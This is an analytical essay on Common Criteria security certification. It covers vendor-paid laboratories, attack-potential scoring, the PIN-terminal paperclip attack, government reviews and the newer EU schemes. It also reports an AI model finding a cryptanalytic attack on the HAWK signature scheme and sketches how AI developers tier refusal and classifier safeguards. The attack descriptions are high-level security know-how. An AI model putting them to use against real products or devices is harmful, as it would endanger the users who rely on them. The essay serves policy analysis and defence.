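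A certified product can remain in use long after its evaluation. Suppose a passport chip receives its certificate in 2020 and a government buys the chip until the certificate expires in 2025. The last passports, valid for ten years, will be in use until 2035, 15 years after the evaluation. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) notes that software updates can't always correct a flaw in such documents, and suggests shorter validity periods as an alternative.

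Eurosmart advises governments to stop buying a chip as soon as a reassessment goes badly, and to move to a new generation about every three years. For cards already issued, it wants the law to allow continued use after the certificate is no longer valid, provided the government assesses the risk and takes other precautions. Otherwise, it argues, millions of documents could become useless overnight, and citizens could lose the ability to make legally binding signatures. EU law on the cards that record truck drivers' hours already makes this distinction between new cards and cards in use. Chip makers benefit from this leniency, but Estonia's difficulty in replacing 750,000 identity cards suggests that the problem is real. A less convenient option would be to issue documents that expire sooner, but governments would pay more and chip makers would sell more chips.

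### What AI does to the points

Five years between evaluations is a long time when finding flaws is quickly getting easier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), researchers at the university and at the Dutch institute CWI helped design HAWK. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years as a candidate for an American standard.

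Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the lattice, or grid of points, on which HAWK is built. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed this key idea as infeasible before another made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project.

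HAWK had no Common Criteria certificate, nobody had deployed it, and evaluators wouldn't have judged the strength of the algorithm anyway. Only the effort of finding the attack matters for certified products. The search took 60 hours, which scores 1 on the general points scale, and the supervisor might count as proficient, which scores 3. Even if an evaluator added 4 points for specialised equipment because of the computing bill, the total would be 8, which rates as basic. An expert who needs more than six months would score 25.

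The scale has no row for money. An attacker who can afford to run many copies of a model at once shortens the elapsed time and so lowers the score, however much the copies cost. A foreign government can afford $100,000, though a teenager can't, and many vendors spend more than that on a certificate.

The two flaws in the Tarn 40 show which ratings are most likely to go out of date. The malformed packet scored 16 if an expert needed ten weeks for it, and the timing attack scored 20. Suppose a proficient attacker with an AI model can now find either flaw within a few days.

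| | Malformed packet | Timing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ten weeks falls to one: 10 → 1 | Seven weeks falls to less than four: 7 → 4 |
| Expertise | Expert to proficient: 6 → 3 | Expert to proficient: 6 → 3 |
| Knowledge, access and equipment | 0, unchanged | 7, unchanged |
| **Total** | **16 → 4, basic** | **20 → 14, moderate** |

The malformed packet would now make the firewall fail at every grade. The timing attack would still be acceptable at AVA_VAN.3, because the attacker has to probe the ministry's own firewall for three weeks and needs the vendor's confidential design notes, and a model can't do much about either. It also can't do much about attacks on chips that require stealing the device and measuring it with expensive equipment, although it might help find a method that needs less access to the device and less equipment. High grades are therefore likely to become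 weak evidence of security sooner for firewalls and operating systems than for chips, because time and expertise often make up most of the score for firewalls and operating systems.

These scores are rough guesses. HAWK was one of Anthropic's two best results, and the company reports improvements of less than tenfold against several older algorithms, including the SHA-1 hash function. Anthropic also sells the model, though it published code that demonstrates the attack. Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Two researchers took nearly a month to confirm another of the model's attacks, on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Checking is less of an obstacle for someone attacking a firewall, who can buy one and test the attack on it.

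Evidence from certified products is less direct. Anthropic reports that the same model had earlier found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, caused by programming mistakes rather than weak algorithms. Many certified products contain such libraries, so some of them probably had the same flaws. However, Anthropic doesn't link any of the flaws to a certificate. To establish a link, researchers would have to compare the affected library versions with the component lists that vendors give to laboratories.

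Laboratories can use these models too, and a search that costs $100,000 or less could make a new evaluation at any level more thorough. For products that already have a certificate, the obvious place to start is the residual vulnerabilities that evaluators accepted only because they seemed to need months of expert work. Some of those may be missing from the laboratory's reports. At AVA_VAN.3, Sweden's limit for reporting residual vulnerabilities works out to 19 points, so evaluators there would have left out the Tarn 40's timing attack when it scored 20. At its lower score of 14, the attack belongs in the report, but evaluators would have to find it again unless they had kept their own notes.

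## Who pays the laboratory and what stays unpublished

The product's vendor chooses and pays the laboratory whose evaluators decide how long to search for flaws and how many points an attack scores. If vendors prefer lenient laboratories, a higher level might not lead to fewer exploited flaws. A certification body can easily check whether a laboratory examined the right documents and ran the required tests, but it's much harder to check whether the evaluators thought carefully about what might be wrong. A laboratory that wants to save money could therefore do all the paperwork for EAL4 with little more searching than at EAL2.

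### The argument about incentives

Under the Orange Book, the American standard of the 1980s, NSA engineers evaluated products themselves and vendors did not pay for the work. A vendor needed a government sponsor, and the process often took two to three years. European governments let commercial laboratories do most of the evaluation at the vendor's expense, and Common Criteria adopted that model to get more products evaluated at lower cost.

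Two papers set out what can go wrong: Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*. Together, they make roughly this argument:

1. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.
2. Buyers can't judge how well the laboratory did its work.
3. Vendors therefore choose lenient laboratories, and strict ones lose business.
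4. The people who bear the losses when a product fails have no say in any of this.

Vendors choose and pay the laboratory. There is good evidence that buyers struggle to judge a certificate, let alone the work behind it. In March 2025 the Swedish firewall company Clavister announced an EAL4+ certificate for what it called its latest AI-powered software. Three months later, it clarified that the AI functions were not part of the Security Target (Clavister, 2025). Earlier, IBM's 4758, a tamper-proof box for banks' secret keys, earned the highest rating under the FIPS 140 encryption standard. Researchers then extracted keys through the software that ran on it. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers hadn't known that the rating didn't cover this software.

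Economists call this a market for lemons. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay more than $1,500 for a car of unknown quality, so owners of good cars don't sell, and soon only the bad cars are for sale, at $1,000. Certification is supposed to solve this problem by helping buyers identify good products. But if buyers can't tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, the same problem arises among laboratories, because a vendor gains nothing by paying for the careful one.

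The evidence that vendors shop for lenient laboratories is mostly anecdotal. In *Under attack*, a 2007 Route Fifty article, Shapiro described vendors who negotiate with one evaluator and go to another if they don't get what they want. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said in the same article that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. These accounts are plausible, but a laboratory that lost a customer over price or speed might also attribute the loss to its high standards. Certification Reports usually name the laboratory, so researchers could check whether products evaluated by some laboratories later turn out to have more flaws than similar products evaluated by others.

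The argument is stronger for bank terminals and identity cards than for government firewalls, because the people who bear the losses have less say. Estonians couldn't choose the chip in their identity cards, and shoppers can't choose the terminal that reads their bank card. But a ministry that buys a firewall suffers directly if attackers get in, and its government helps to run the scheme. Anderson and Fuloria see a similar advantage in industrial control systems, where the plant owner both buys the equipment and pays for any damage.

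### The PIN-entry devices

The best-documented case concerns the keypads on British shop counters where customers insert a bank card and type a PIN, which the card's chip checks. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece.

Both models had passed an evaluation for Visa, the card company. To pass, a device had to meet at least one of four conditions:

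- Defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device.
- It would detect a bug inserted to steal PINs.
- Inserting such a bug would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting such a bug would cost more than $25,000.

The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation for APACS, the British banks' payments association, against a Common Criteria Protection Profile. The profile required the device to resist the addition of any PIN-tapping equipment, either by detecting it with high probability or by responding automatically.

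Neither device met these requirements. Both had protections, such as switches that reacted when someone opened the case, which guarded the banks' secret keys fairly well. But the PIN and card details passed unencrypted between the card and the device, along a connection that the protections didn't cover. The researchers tapped this connection with a paperclip on one model and a needle on the other, and with practice they could attach the tap in minutes. A criminal could use the recorded details to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. On their web page about the case, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the researchers estimate that the recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds. They also demonstrated the attack for the BBC on a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent.

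The laboratories may have faced an impossible task. The team proposed another attack, which hid a thin circuit in the card slot, and doubted that any cheap, compact device could prevent it. Cards that encrypted the PIN would have helped more, but the banks had chosen simpler cards, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. An honest evaluator should still have failed the devices. A survey written mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico's own engineers, had already described this kind of weakness.

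The team wrote to the organisations involved in November 2007. Most of them replied only in February 2008, when the BBC was about to broadcast its report:

- **APACS** denied that the evaluations were defective, said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed, and kept the devices in use. It refused to name the laboratory or release its report.
- **GCHQ**, the intelligence agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, said that the Ingenico had been "evaluated" but never "certified", so it had no oversight of the work.
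- **VeriFone**, which had taken over the Dione brand, referred the researchers to the others. **Ingenico** didn't answer their questions.
- **Visa** said it had learned nothing new. In a letter on the day of the broadcast, Dunn (2008), its senior vice president for fraud management, questioned how much effort the attacks really took.

GCHQ had approved the Protection Profile, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that Chip & PIN machines are vulnerable to attack*. It also told the researchers that it didn't object to anyone calling a product "Common Criteria Evaluated", as long as they didn't call it "Certified". Few shoppers would notice the difference, and Patel, writing almost two decades later, still calls the device certified.

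Criminals exploited this type of weakness. Murdoch and colleagues write that criminals were attacking the Ingenico terminal in similar ways before the research appeared. Drimer and colleagues knew of two court cases in which defendants allegedly stole eight-figure sums with tampered terminals, though APACS called the number of compromised devices minimal.

The case isn't evidence against any assurance level, because no certification body had issued a certificate. It shows that a licensed laboratory using the Common Criteria method could pass a device that people who study the subject could defeat with a paperclip. But it is weaker evidence about the full scheme, because the device had not gone through the government review that defenders of Common Criteria rely on. British terminals still need to pass an evaluation under the Common Criteria methodology, according to UK Finance (2024), the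 banking trade association.

### Do reviews and sanctions keep laboratories honest?

Defenders of the system mainly reply that certification bodies review every evaluation, that a careless laboratory can lose its licence, and that bad work damages a scheme's reputation.

The reviews change some evaluations. Patel found a published Security Target whose revision history shows that the vendor expanded the TOE in response to the certifier's observations. This is direct evidence of a reviewer refusing a scope that was too narrow. ENISA notes that certification bodies also check the laboratories, including the competence of their evaluators. In Germany, laboratories must consult the certification body before they take on an evaluation at the higher levels.

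A reviewer mostly works from the laboratory's report, which can't include attacks that nobody thought of. The reviewer may also be a business, like the certification arm of the laboratory company atsec. Sweden's national accreditation body oversees that arm, according to atsec's *Common Criteria Product Certification*, and private ownership doesn't mean that its reviews are lax. But vendors who can choose both their laboratory and their certification body can look for leniency in each.

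Losing a licence would be a serious penalty, but it seems to be rare. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost one, even when researchers later found flaws in products it had passed. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. Accreditation bodies do penalise laboratories. UKAS, the British accreditation body, reports on its *Sanctions* page that it fully suspended three testing laboratories between April and June 2026 and withdrew accreditation from another, but it doesn't say there what these laboratories test. UKAS says elsewhere that a suspended laboratory can't offer accredited services.

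There are also milder controls than revocation. Approvals on BSI's list of testing laboratories have end dates, although three German laboratories have been on it since 1992 or January 1993. TrustCB, a certification body, has given a French laboratory run by Thales only a provisional licence for the EU scheme's "substantial" level. A certification body can also ask for more tests or delay a certificate without telling the public. The lack of known revocations could mean that these milder controls work, or that nobody wants to revoke an approval.

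Suppose a proper search for flaws in the Tarn 40 costs the laboratory an extra $30,000, and its licence is worth $3 million in future profit. Skipping the search makes sense financially unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than one percentage point. A small but real risk would therefore be enough to keep the laboratory careful, even without concern for its reputation. If the risk is practically zero, the laboratory's only reasons to do the search are reputation and professional pride.

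Concern for reputation can also discourage governments from acting. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected to French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours, because they considered them insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French side wrote a Protection Profile that suited its industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then had to accept the result or challenge a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted the result. This account comes from Anderson's textbook, and Anderson co-wrote all three critical papers discussed here, so these sources are not independent of one another.

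Sanctions on products are easier to find. Heise reported that after Roche published the EUCLEAK attack, some products certified by BSI apparently had to be certified again because they met the criteria only with updated software. The vendor pays for this, while a laboratory gets another paid evaluation.

### What outsiders can't check

Reputation works best when buyers can see who did bad work and why. The schemes publish some of the documents buyers need to judge this, but not the most useful ones.

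| Document | Published? | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Security Target | Yes | The vendor's claims, assumptions and scope |
| Certification Report | Yes | A summary of the evaluation and its result |
| Evaluation Technical Report | No | The laboratory's findings and verdicts, with reasons |
| Maintenance Report | Yes | A short notice that a certificate covers a changed version |
| Impact Analysis Report | No | The vendor's reasons for calling its changes minor |

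Without the Evaluation Technical Report, an outsider usually can't find out which attacks the evaluators considered, how they scored them or which residual vulnerabilities they accepted. Researchers also can't count the flaws that evaluators found and vendors fixed before certification. That count would be the most direct evidence that evaluation works, and its absence hampers defenders of the higher levels as much as critics. Outsiders would also need the Impact Analysis Report to judge a vendor's argument that a new flaw lies outside the target of evaluation (TOE).

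Failed evaluations are also hard to see. If the Tarn 40's vendor abandoned an evaluation at one laboratory and passed at another, the list of certified products would show only the pass. Nondisclosure agreements make it hard to compile figures for a whole programme, too.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of residual vulnerabilities would help attackers, and vendors wouldn't hand over source code if competitors could read about it. Shapiro wants all the evidence to be public, including source code, which would exclude most commercial products. A scheme could more easily publish the hours evaluators spent searching, the number of flaws they found at each AVA_VAN grade, and the details of each flaw some time after the vendor had fixed it.

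Even the full report wouldn't let a reader check every test result. Patel gives the example of an evaluator who types a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recorded traffic shows that the device closed the connection but not why, so a reader has to rely on the evaluator's notes for the reason.

Secrecy does the most harm when someone uses a certificate against a person who can't examine the evaluation behind it. In disputes over card fraud, British banks have asked courts to treat certification as evidence that the customer was careless or dishonest. Murdoch and colleagues say the banks often don't disclose the evaluation reports, so the customer's experts can't look for gaps.

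Drimer and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on publishing reports. The certification body would pay anyone who finds a vulnerability in a product on which the public has to rely $10,000 if the product was evaluated at EAL3, or $100,000 at EAL4. Careless laboratories would then cost their regulator money. Researchers could also compare how often people claim the rewards at each level, which would provide evidence on whether levels matter. However, the scheme would give vendors another reason to keep weak parts of a product outside the TOE.

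### Website seals that attracted worse websites

When certification is easy to get, the worst sellers may have the most reason to buy it, a problem called adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured this for website seals. A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. Edelman compared the member lists of two seal programmes with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites, signed up with new e-mail addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on test computers to look for spyware.

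| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

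TRUSTe took payment from the sites it certified and relied largely on what they said about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members did better, but with only three bad sites the difference could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, however, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant.

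Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named had left the programme and a third had never been certified. Removing all three would lower the share of bad members only to about 5.1%.

The result only partly applies to Common Criteria. The owner of a dishonest website knowingly profits from the behaviour that a seal is supposed to rule out, whereas a firewall vendor gains nothing from a buffer overflow and usually doesn't know it's there. TRUSTe charged at most $7,999 a year, while a Common Criteria evaluation costs far more and includes real tests. It would be surprising if the same effect made certified firewalls twice as bad as uncertified ones.

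A milder form of adverse selection is more likely. A certificate is a good signal if it costs more to earn for a bad product than for a good one, which should be true at EAL4 because a vendor with badly organised code has more to document and repair. But the vendor can avoid much of that cost by leaving the worst code out of the TOE, as the Tarn 40's vendor did with the staff portal. A high assurance level is therefore more informative when someone other than the vendor decides what the evaluation must cover.

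## What government reviews found and how the level system changed

Laboratories keep their findings private, but the governments that run the schemes can ask about them. Between 2003 and 2006, American officials held a congressional hearing, conducted an audit and commissioned a study to examine whether Common Criteria evaluation worked. They learned a lot about cost and delay but very little about whether evaluated products were harder to attack.

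### A hearing after Blaster

In September 2003, about a month after the Blaster worm began to spread, a House subcommittee considered whether all federal agencies should have to buy certified security software. The requirement then applied only to national security systems and the Department of Defense. The chairman asked Edward Roback, who ran the computer security division at the standards agency NIST, why the evaluation of Windows had missed the flaw that Blaster exploited. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Exploring Common Criteria* (2004), Roback said that evaluations at the low levels look at things like documentation, that detailed code review comes only at the very high levels, and that even those reviews depend on human judgement.

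Roback suggested that a higher level would have been more likely to catch the flaw. That is plausible, since EAL4 evaluators read only a sample of the Windows 2000 code, but he gave no figures to support it. He also wanted more data before anyone extended the purchasing rule to other agencies, including evidence on whether it was pushing vendors to improve security.

Michael Fleming of the NSA told the subcommittee that evaluation didn't make products completely secure, especially at the lower levels, and that many vendors didn't aim for the higher ones. Vendors had little reason to, because the purchasing rule set no minimum level. Officials had reasoned that any evaluation was better than none, and they hoped to raise the levels over time.

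### The GAO audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the American scheme from May 2005 to February 2006 for its report *Information Assurance* (2006). It sent a questionnaire to 24 major federal agencies, all of which replied, and interviewed vendors, laboratories, government officials and two industry groups. It chose market-leading vendors, so the interviews probably provide little evidence about small companies that found evaluation too expensive.

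Eighteen of the agencies had bought products evaluated under the scheme, and 15 of these reported benefits. Eleven said the list of evaluated products helped them decide what to buy, and nine said they got thorough and accurate documentation. Ten agencies reported problems. All ten said the listed products weren't the latest versions, and seven couldn't find the products they needed. None of the benefits the GAO lists from the survey concerns break-ins or flaws discovered after purchase.

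The audit's most important finding was that NIAP, which runs the American scheme, had not collected data on what evaluators found and what vendors fixed. The laboratories had this data, but NIAP officials said nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors made it hard to collect. The GAO thought laboratories could release summary figures while respecting these agreements, and recommended that NIAP consider collecting and reporting the number of findings, flaws and fixes.

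The Department of Defense agreed and said that NIAP was already researching possible metrics. The department described the goal as demonstrating that evaluations provide value, which assumes that they do. It is unclear whether NIAP ever published any such metrics. NIAP was also short of staff for its existing work. It lost about ten of the validators who review laboratories' work in the 2005 fiscal year, and by February 2006 it had 142 products in evaluation. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), John Pescatore, an analyst at the research company Gartner, said that NIAP wasn't replacing its experienced testing staff.

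Shapiro, who had criticized the Windows certificate, told Route Fifty a year later that the scheme was fundamentally sound but that the lack of a feedback loop spoiled it.

### Flaws fixed before certification

Flaws that vendors fix before a product goes on sale don't get CVE numbers, so counting them requires figures from the laboratories or their overseers. A few such figures exist. NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, gave some at a conference covered in *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (Yasin, 2004), and NIAP officials gave others to the GAO. NIST's counts for FIPS 140, the separate North American scheme for encryption modules, appear in Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) and in a 2011 NIST handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*.

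| Scheme | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria (US) | 2004 | Testing removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products; about 40% gained or extended security features |
| Common Criteria (US) | 2006 | Flaws in nearly all products; two to three fixes per evaluation on average |
| FIPS 140, encryption modules | 2002 | 80 of 164 modules (49%) had security flaws |
| FIPS 140, algorithms | 2002 | 88 of 332 algorithms (27%) had security flaws |
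| FIPS 140, encryption modules | 2011 | Vendors corrected security flaws in 61% of modules during testing |

The two Common Criteria results can both be right, because many flaws are not exploitable. NIAP had 127 evaluated products on its list in February 2006. At two to three fixes per product, evaluation would have led to roughly 250 to 380 fixes. That many fixes per product is a benefit, but a small one for large products such as Windows, in which Microsoft fixed 14 vulnerabilities with a single bulletin in April 2004.

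Both results also come from the people who ran the programme. Schaffer said that every product evaluated so far had passed, which could mean that vendors fixed whatever the laboratories found. But the GAO notes that a vendor could instead remove a faulty feature from the evaluation. If an evaluator found a flaw in the Tarn 40's audit log, for example, the vendor could repair the log or stop claiming that the firewall has a secure one. The firewall would pass either way, but customers would still get the flaw if the vendor only dropped the claim.

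Vendors' own accounts are favourable. The GAO reports that evaluation had found flaws in the products or documentation of all four vendors it cites. Officials at six of the seven vendors it visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products. Better development could matter more than fixing individual flaws, because it carries over to later versions and to products that nobody evaluates. But this improvement is harder to check, and none of the vendors seems to have given figures. Many of the flaws were in documentation, and attackers can't exploit most documentation errors. One laboratory had found such flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated.

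The percentages for encryption modules are higher, but that doesn't mean those laboratories search better. As Roback told Congress, encryption algorithms have exact specifications that allow exact tests, unlike a firewall with millions of lines of code. The flaws NIST counted in modules in 2002 concerned physical security, random number generation and key management, for which the FIPS standard sets specific requirements.

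NIST concluded in 2011 that without its programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes vendors would have sold the modules with the same flaws if testing had not been required. Some vendors would probably have found the flaws themselves, and others may have relied on the laboratory to find them. NIST (2026) also writes that it has struggled to keep up with the number of modules to review and the faster pace of software releases.

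None of these figures is broken down by level, but Schaffer put the price of an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and that of an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000. An EAL4 evaluation would therefore have to lead to three or four times as many fixes, or to more important ones, to be equally good value.

A count of fixes at each level would help, but a laboratory that finds five flaws out of 500 in an operating system has done worse than one that finds two out of four in a small gateway. Officials could estimate the share found by giving the same product to two laboratories that work separately. If the first finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then the estimated total is

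N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first laboratory finds eight flaws, the second finds six, and four of these are the same. The product then has about 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 flaws, and the first laboratory found two thirds of them. Both laboratories would tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimated total too low and the share each laboratory found too high. But officials could use the same method at EAL2 and EAL4 and compare the results without publishing details of the flaws.

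### The Institute for Defense Analyses review

In its 2003 cybersecurity strategy, the White House ordered a review of how well NIAP was dealing with security flaws in commercial software. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security assigned it to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government. *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006) presents the results.

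The institute used 11 analysts, two of whom were also NIAP validators. One team read more than 100 policy documents, and another studied how evaluations worked in practice. A third team collected opinions through 45 interviews, a forum with about 45 participants, 76 written comments and earlier reports. It gathered 1,093 statements in total and dropped expectations that came from only one source.

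This was a reasonable way to find out what people thought of the programme, but not whether it reduced flaws. The analysts looked for figures on costs and benefits and found too few for a proper comparison. They also state that they weren't trying to measure effectiveness statistically. They cite other work to argue that most vulnerabilities come from common coding mistakes, many of which automated tools can detect. No assurance level required evaluators to use such tools. Blaster and Sasser both exploited buffer overflows, which fit this argument well.

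The most worrying finding is that vendors could get a failed product certified by claiming less for it. Larsen and colleagues write that evaluations often led vendors to change the product or its claims, and that reducing the claims was usually easier. A vendor that couldn't fix a vulnerability could even rewrite the threats in its Security Target so that it no longer claimed the product resisted that attack, and the certificate would carry the same EAL as before. Nobody had enough data to say how often this happened. A vendor that claimed to meet a Protection Profile had less freedom, because it couldn't drop any of the profile's requirements and still claim to meet it.

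The review also criticized what the levels added. It describes testing below EAL4 as minimal and places the start of serious vulnerability analysis at EAL5, under the version of the standard then in use. Higher levels also required vendors to trace each requirement through more design documents. The analysts thought this work rarely helped anyone find a security flaw, though they relied on their experience and did not count flaws. If they were right, part of the extra cost of a high level paid for paperwork with little effect on security, which could help explain why EALs and CVE counts are so weakly related.

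Many of the people interviewed wanted more technical testing. In 23 interviews, someone asked for a standard set of automated analysis tools, and in 12 someone wanted source code review at every level. Two thought evaluations below EAL5 were a waste of time. The interviewers didn't ask everyone the same questions, so these numbers don't measure how common each opinion was.

The review set out six options, with rough costs compared with NIAP's existing budget:

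| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1. End NIAP and rely on security checks of whole systems | Not estimated |
| 2. Continue as before, with enough staff for the growing workload | 2 times |
| 3. Restore the original plan, including research, testing tools, training and more Protection Profiles | 4 times |
| 4. Add vulnerability testing to every evaluation and require approved software tools | 6 times |
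| 5. Also combine product evaluation with security checks of whole systems | 8 times |
| 6. Develop a completely new approach | Not estimated |

Larsen and colleagues recommended at least the third option, followed by parts of the fourth and fifth. The fourth would have done the most to address the coding mistakes that attackers were exploiting. For products that need little assurance, the analysts suggested assessing vendors instead of products. An assessor would spend about a week checking how a company writes, tests and repairs its software, for $20,000 to $30,000, and would return every year or two. This resembles Microsoft's attempt to prevent flaws by changing how its programmers worked.

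### The United States drops the levels

In September 2007, NIAP announced that it would limit the products it accepted to those that complied with a US government Protection Profile or aimed for EAL4 or above, if they had national security customers. It later dropped the levels altogether, in 2013 according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a page from the equipment vendor Black Box. NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* also records that NIAP switched to Protection Profiles. The international standard still includes the levels as predefined packages (ISO, 2022), so other countries can continue to use them.

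Black Box says NIAP moved to exact conformance to make evaluations achievable, repeatable and testable, and to reduce the confusion that EALs caused among buyers.

Exact conformance solves much of the problem that Larsen and colleagues described. If the profile requires a secure audit log and the Tarn 40's log fails the test, the vendor has to fix it or go without the certificate. But a profile can leave out parts of a product that attackers target. If it doesn't cover the portal for staff working from home, the laboratory won't test the portal, even if the vendor wants it to.

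American profiles also usually require only a basic search for vulnerabilities, such as AVA_VAN.1. In the earlier example, an EAL4 evaluation that covered half of the Tarn 40's code removed 20 of its 100 flaws. Suppose a Protection Profile covers more of the product, including 70 of the 100 flaws, but the shallower search removes only 10% of them, or 7 flaws. To match the EAL4 evaluation, the evaluators would have to remove about 29% (20 of the 70). They might manage this if the profile's tests were well aimed at common mistakes. Otherwise, certificates would be more consistent under the new system, but the certified products would have more flaws.

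NIAP (2023) says profile-based evaluation offers more precision, clearer purchasing decisions and faster access to commercial products. Agencies had complained to the GAO that evaluated products were old versions or unavailable, so faster access is an improvement. But these benefits don't show that the evaluations remove more flaws.

### Less recognition for high levels

In 2006, countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Larsen and colleagues heard in six interviews that recognition should extend to EAL7, but they heard in nine that evaluations needed to be consistent across laboratories and countries.

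In 2014 the members lowered the general limit to EAL2 and kept EAL4 only for requirements in jointly developed Protection Profiles. Their main stated reason was to get comparable, reproducible and affordable results. This makes sense for governments that have to rely on foreign laboratories, since laboratories in Canada and Japan can run the same tests if they follow a shared profile, while an EAL4 evaluation leaves much more to the evaluators' judgment.

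European countries were a partial exception because they had a separate agreement that covered certificates up to EAL4 for most products and up to EAL7 for smart cards and some similar hardware. This helps explain why European schemes kept issuing so many high-level certificates after the American scheme stopped doing so. Slides about NIAP list 33 countries in the worldwide arrangement, of which 16 issue certificates and the rest, including Britain, only accept them.

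### Europe ties its levels to the attacker

The European Union kept levels but changed what they measure. Its 2019 Cybersecurity Act defines "substantial" assurance in terms of attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" assurance in terms of state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. The EUCC therefore bases its levels on AVA_VAN. "High" starts at AVA_VAN.3, so a vendor can't reach it through better design documents alone.

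The EU created the scheme mainly so that one certificate would be valid in every member country. Vendors have been able to apply for EUCC certificates since February 2025, and laboratories had until February 2026 to finish evaluations started under the national schemes that EUCC replaces. The rules generally reserve AVA_VAN.4 and 5 for product types with agreed evaluation methods, such as smart cards. Most firewalls and operating systems will therefore stop at AVA_VAN.3, so a simple comparison of EUCC grades would again mostly compare software with chips.

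Officials don't seem to have based any of these changes on evidence about which products attackers later exploited. NIAP and the members of the recognition arrangement wanted consistent results, and the EU wanted a single market. Consistency is useful, but laboratories that run the same tests can all miss the same flaw. Without the data the GAO had asked for, officials also couldn't tell whether they lost anything valuable by dropping or limiting the higher levels.

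The EU may soon have better data. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a product with an EUCC certificate, the vendor has to analyse its impact and, where applicable, score the attack and take the certificate's AVA_VAN grade into account. This should show whether the evaluators missed something they should have caught or whether the attack was beyond what the grade covers. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. Officials could match these reports to certificates and calculate how often attackers exploit similar products at different grades. They would have to publish the totals, because outsiders can't see the individual reports.

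## What the record implies for tiered safeguards against AI misuse

Like firewall vendors, AI developers have to convince governments and customers that their products resist attackers, and outsiders can't easily check those claims. A model that helps a biologist can also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. More capable models generally get stronger safeguards, and some developers sort the safeguard requirements into tiers.

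Common Criteria seems to have had little direct influence on these tiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of checking for AI companies and draws its lessons mainly from fields such as aviation, financial auditing, penetration testing and consumer product testing.

### What a tier grades

An EAL mainly indicates how thoroughly a laboratory checked a product, whereas the tiers in AI developers' own frameworks mostly indicate how dangerous a model is.

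| Scheme | Tiers | What a higher tier means |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | EAL1 to EAL7 | Deeper checking and, at some steps, a stronger attacker |
| EUCC | Substantial, high | A stronger attacker |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | ASL-2, ASL-3 | A more dangerous model, which needs stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | High, Critical | A more dangerous model, which needs stronger safeguards |
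| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Deeper checking, with less trust in the company |

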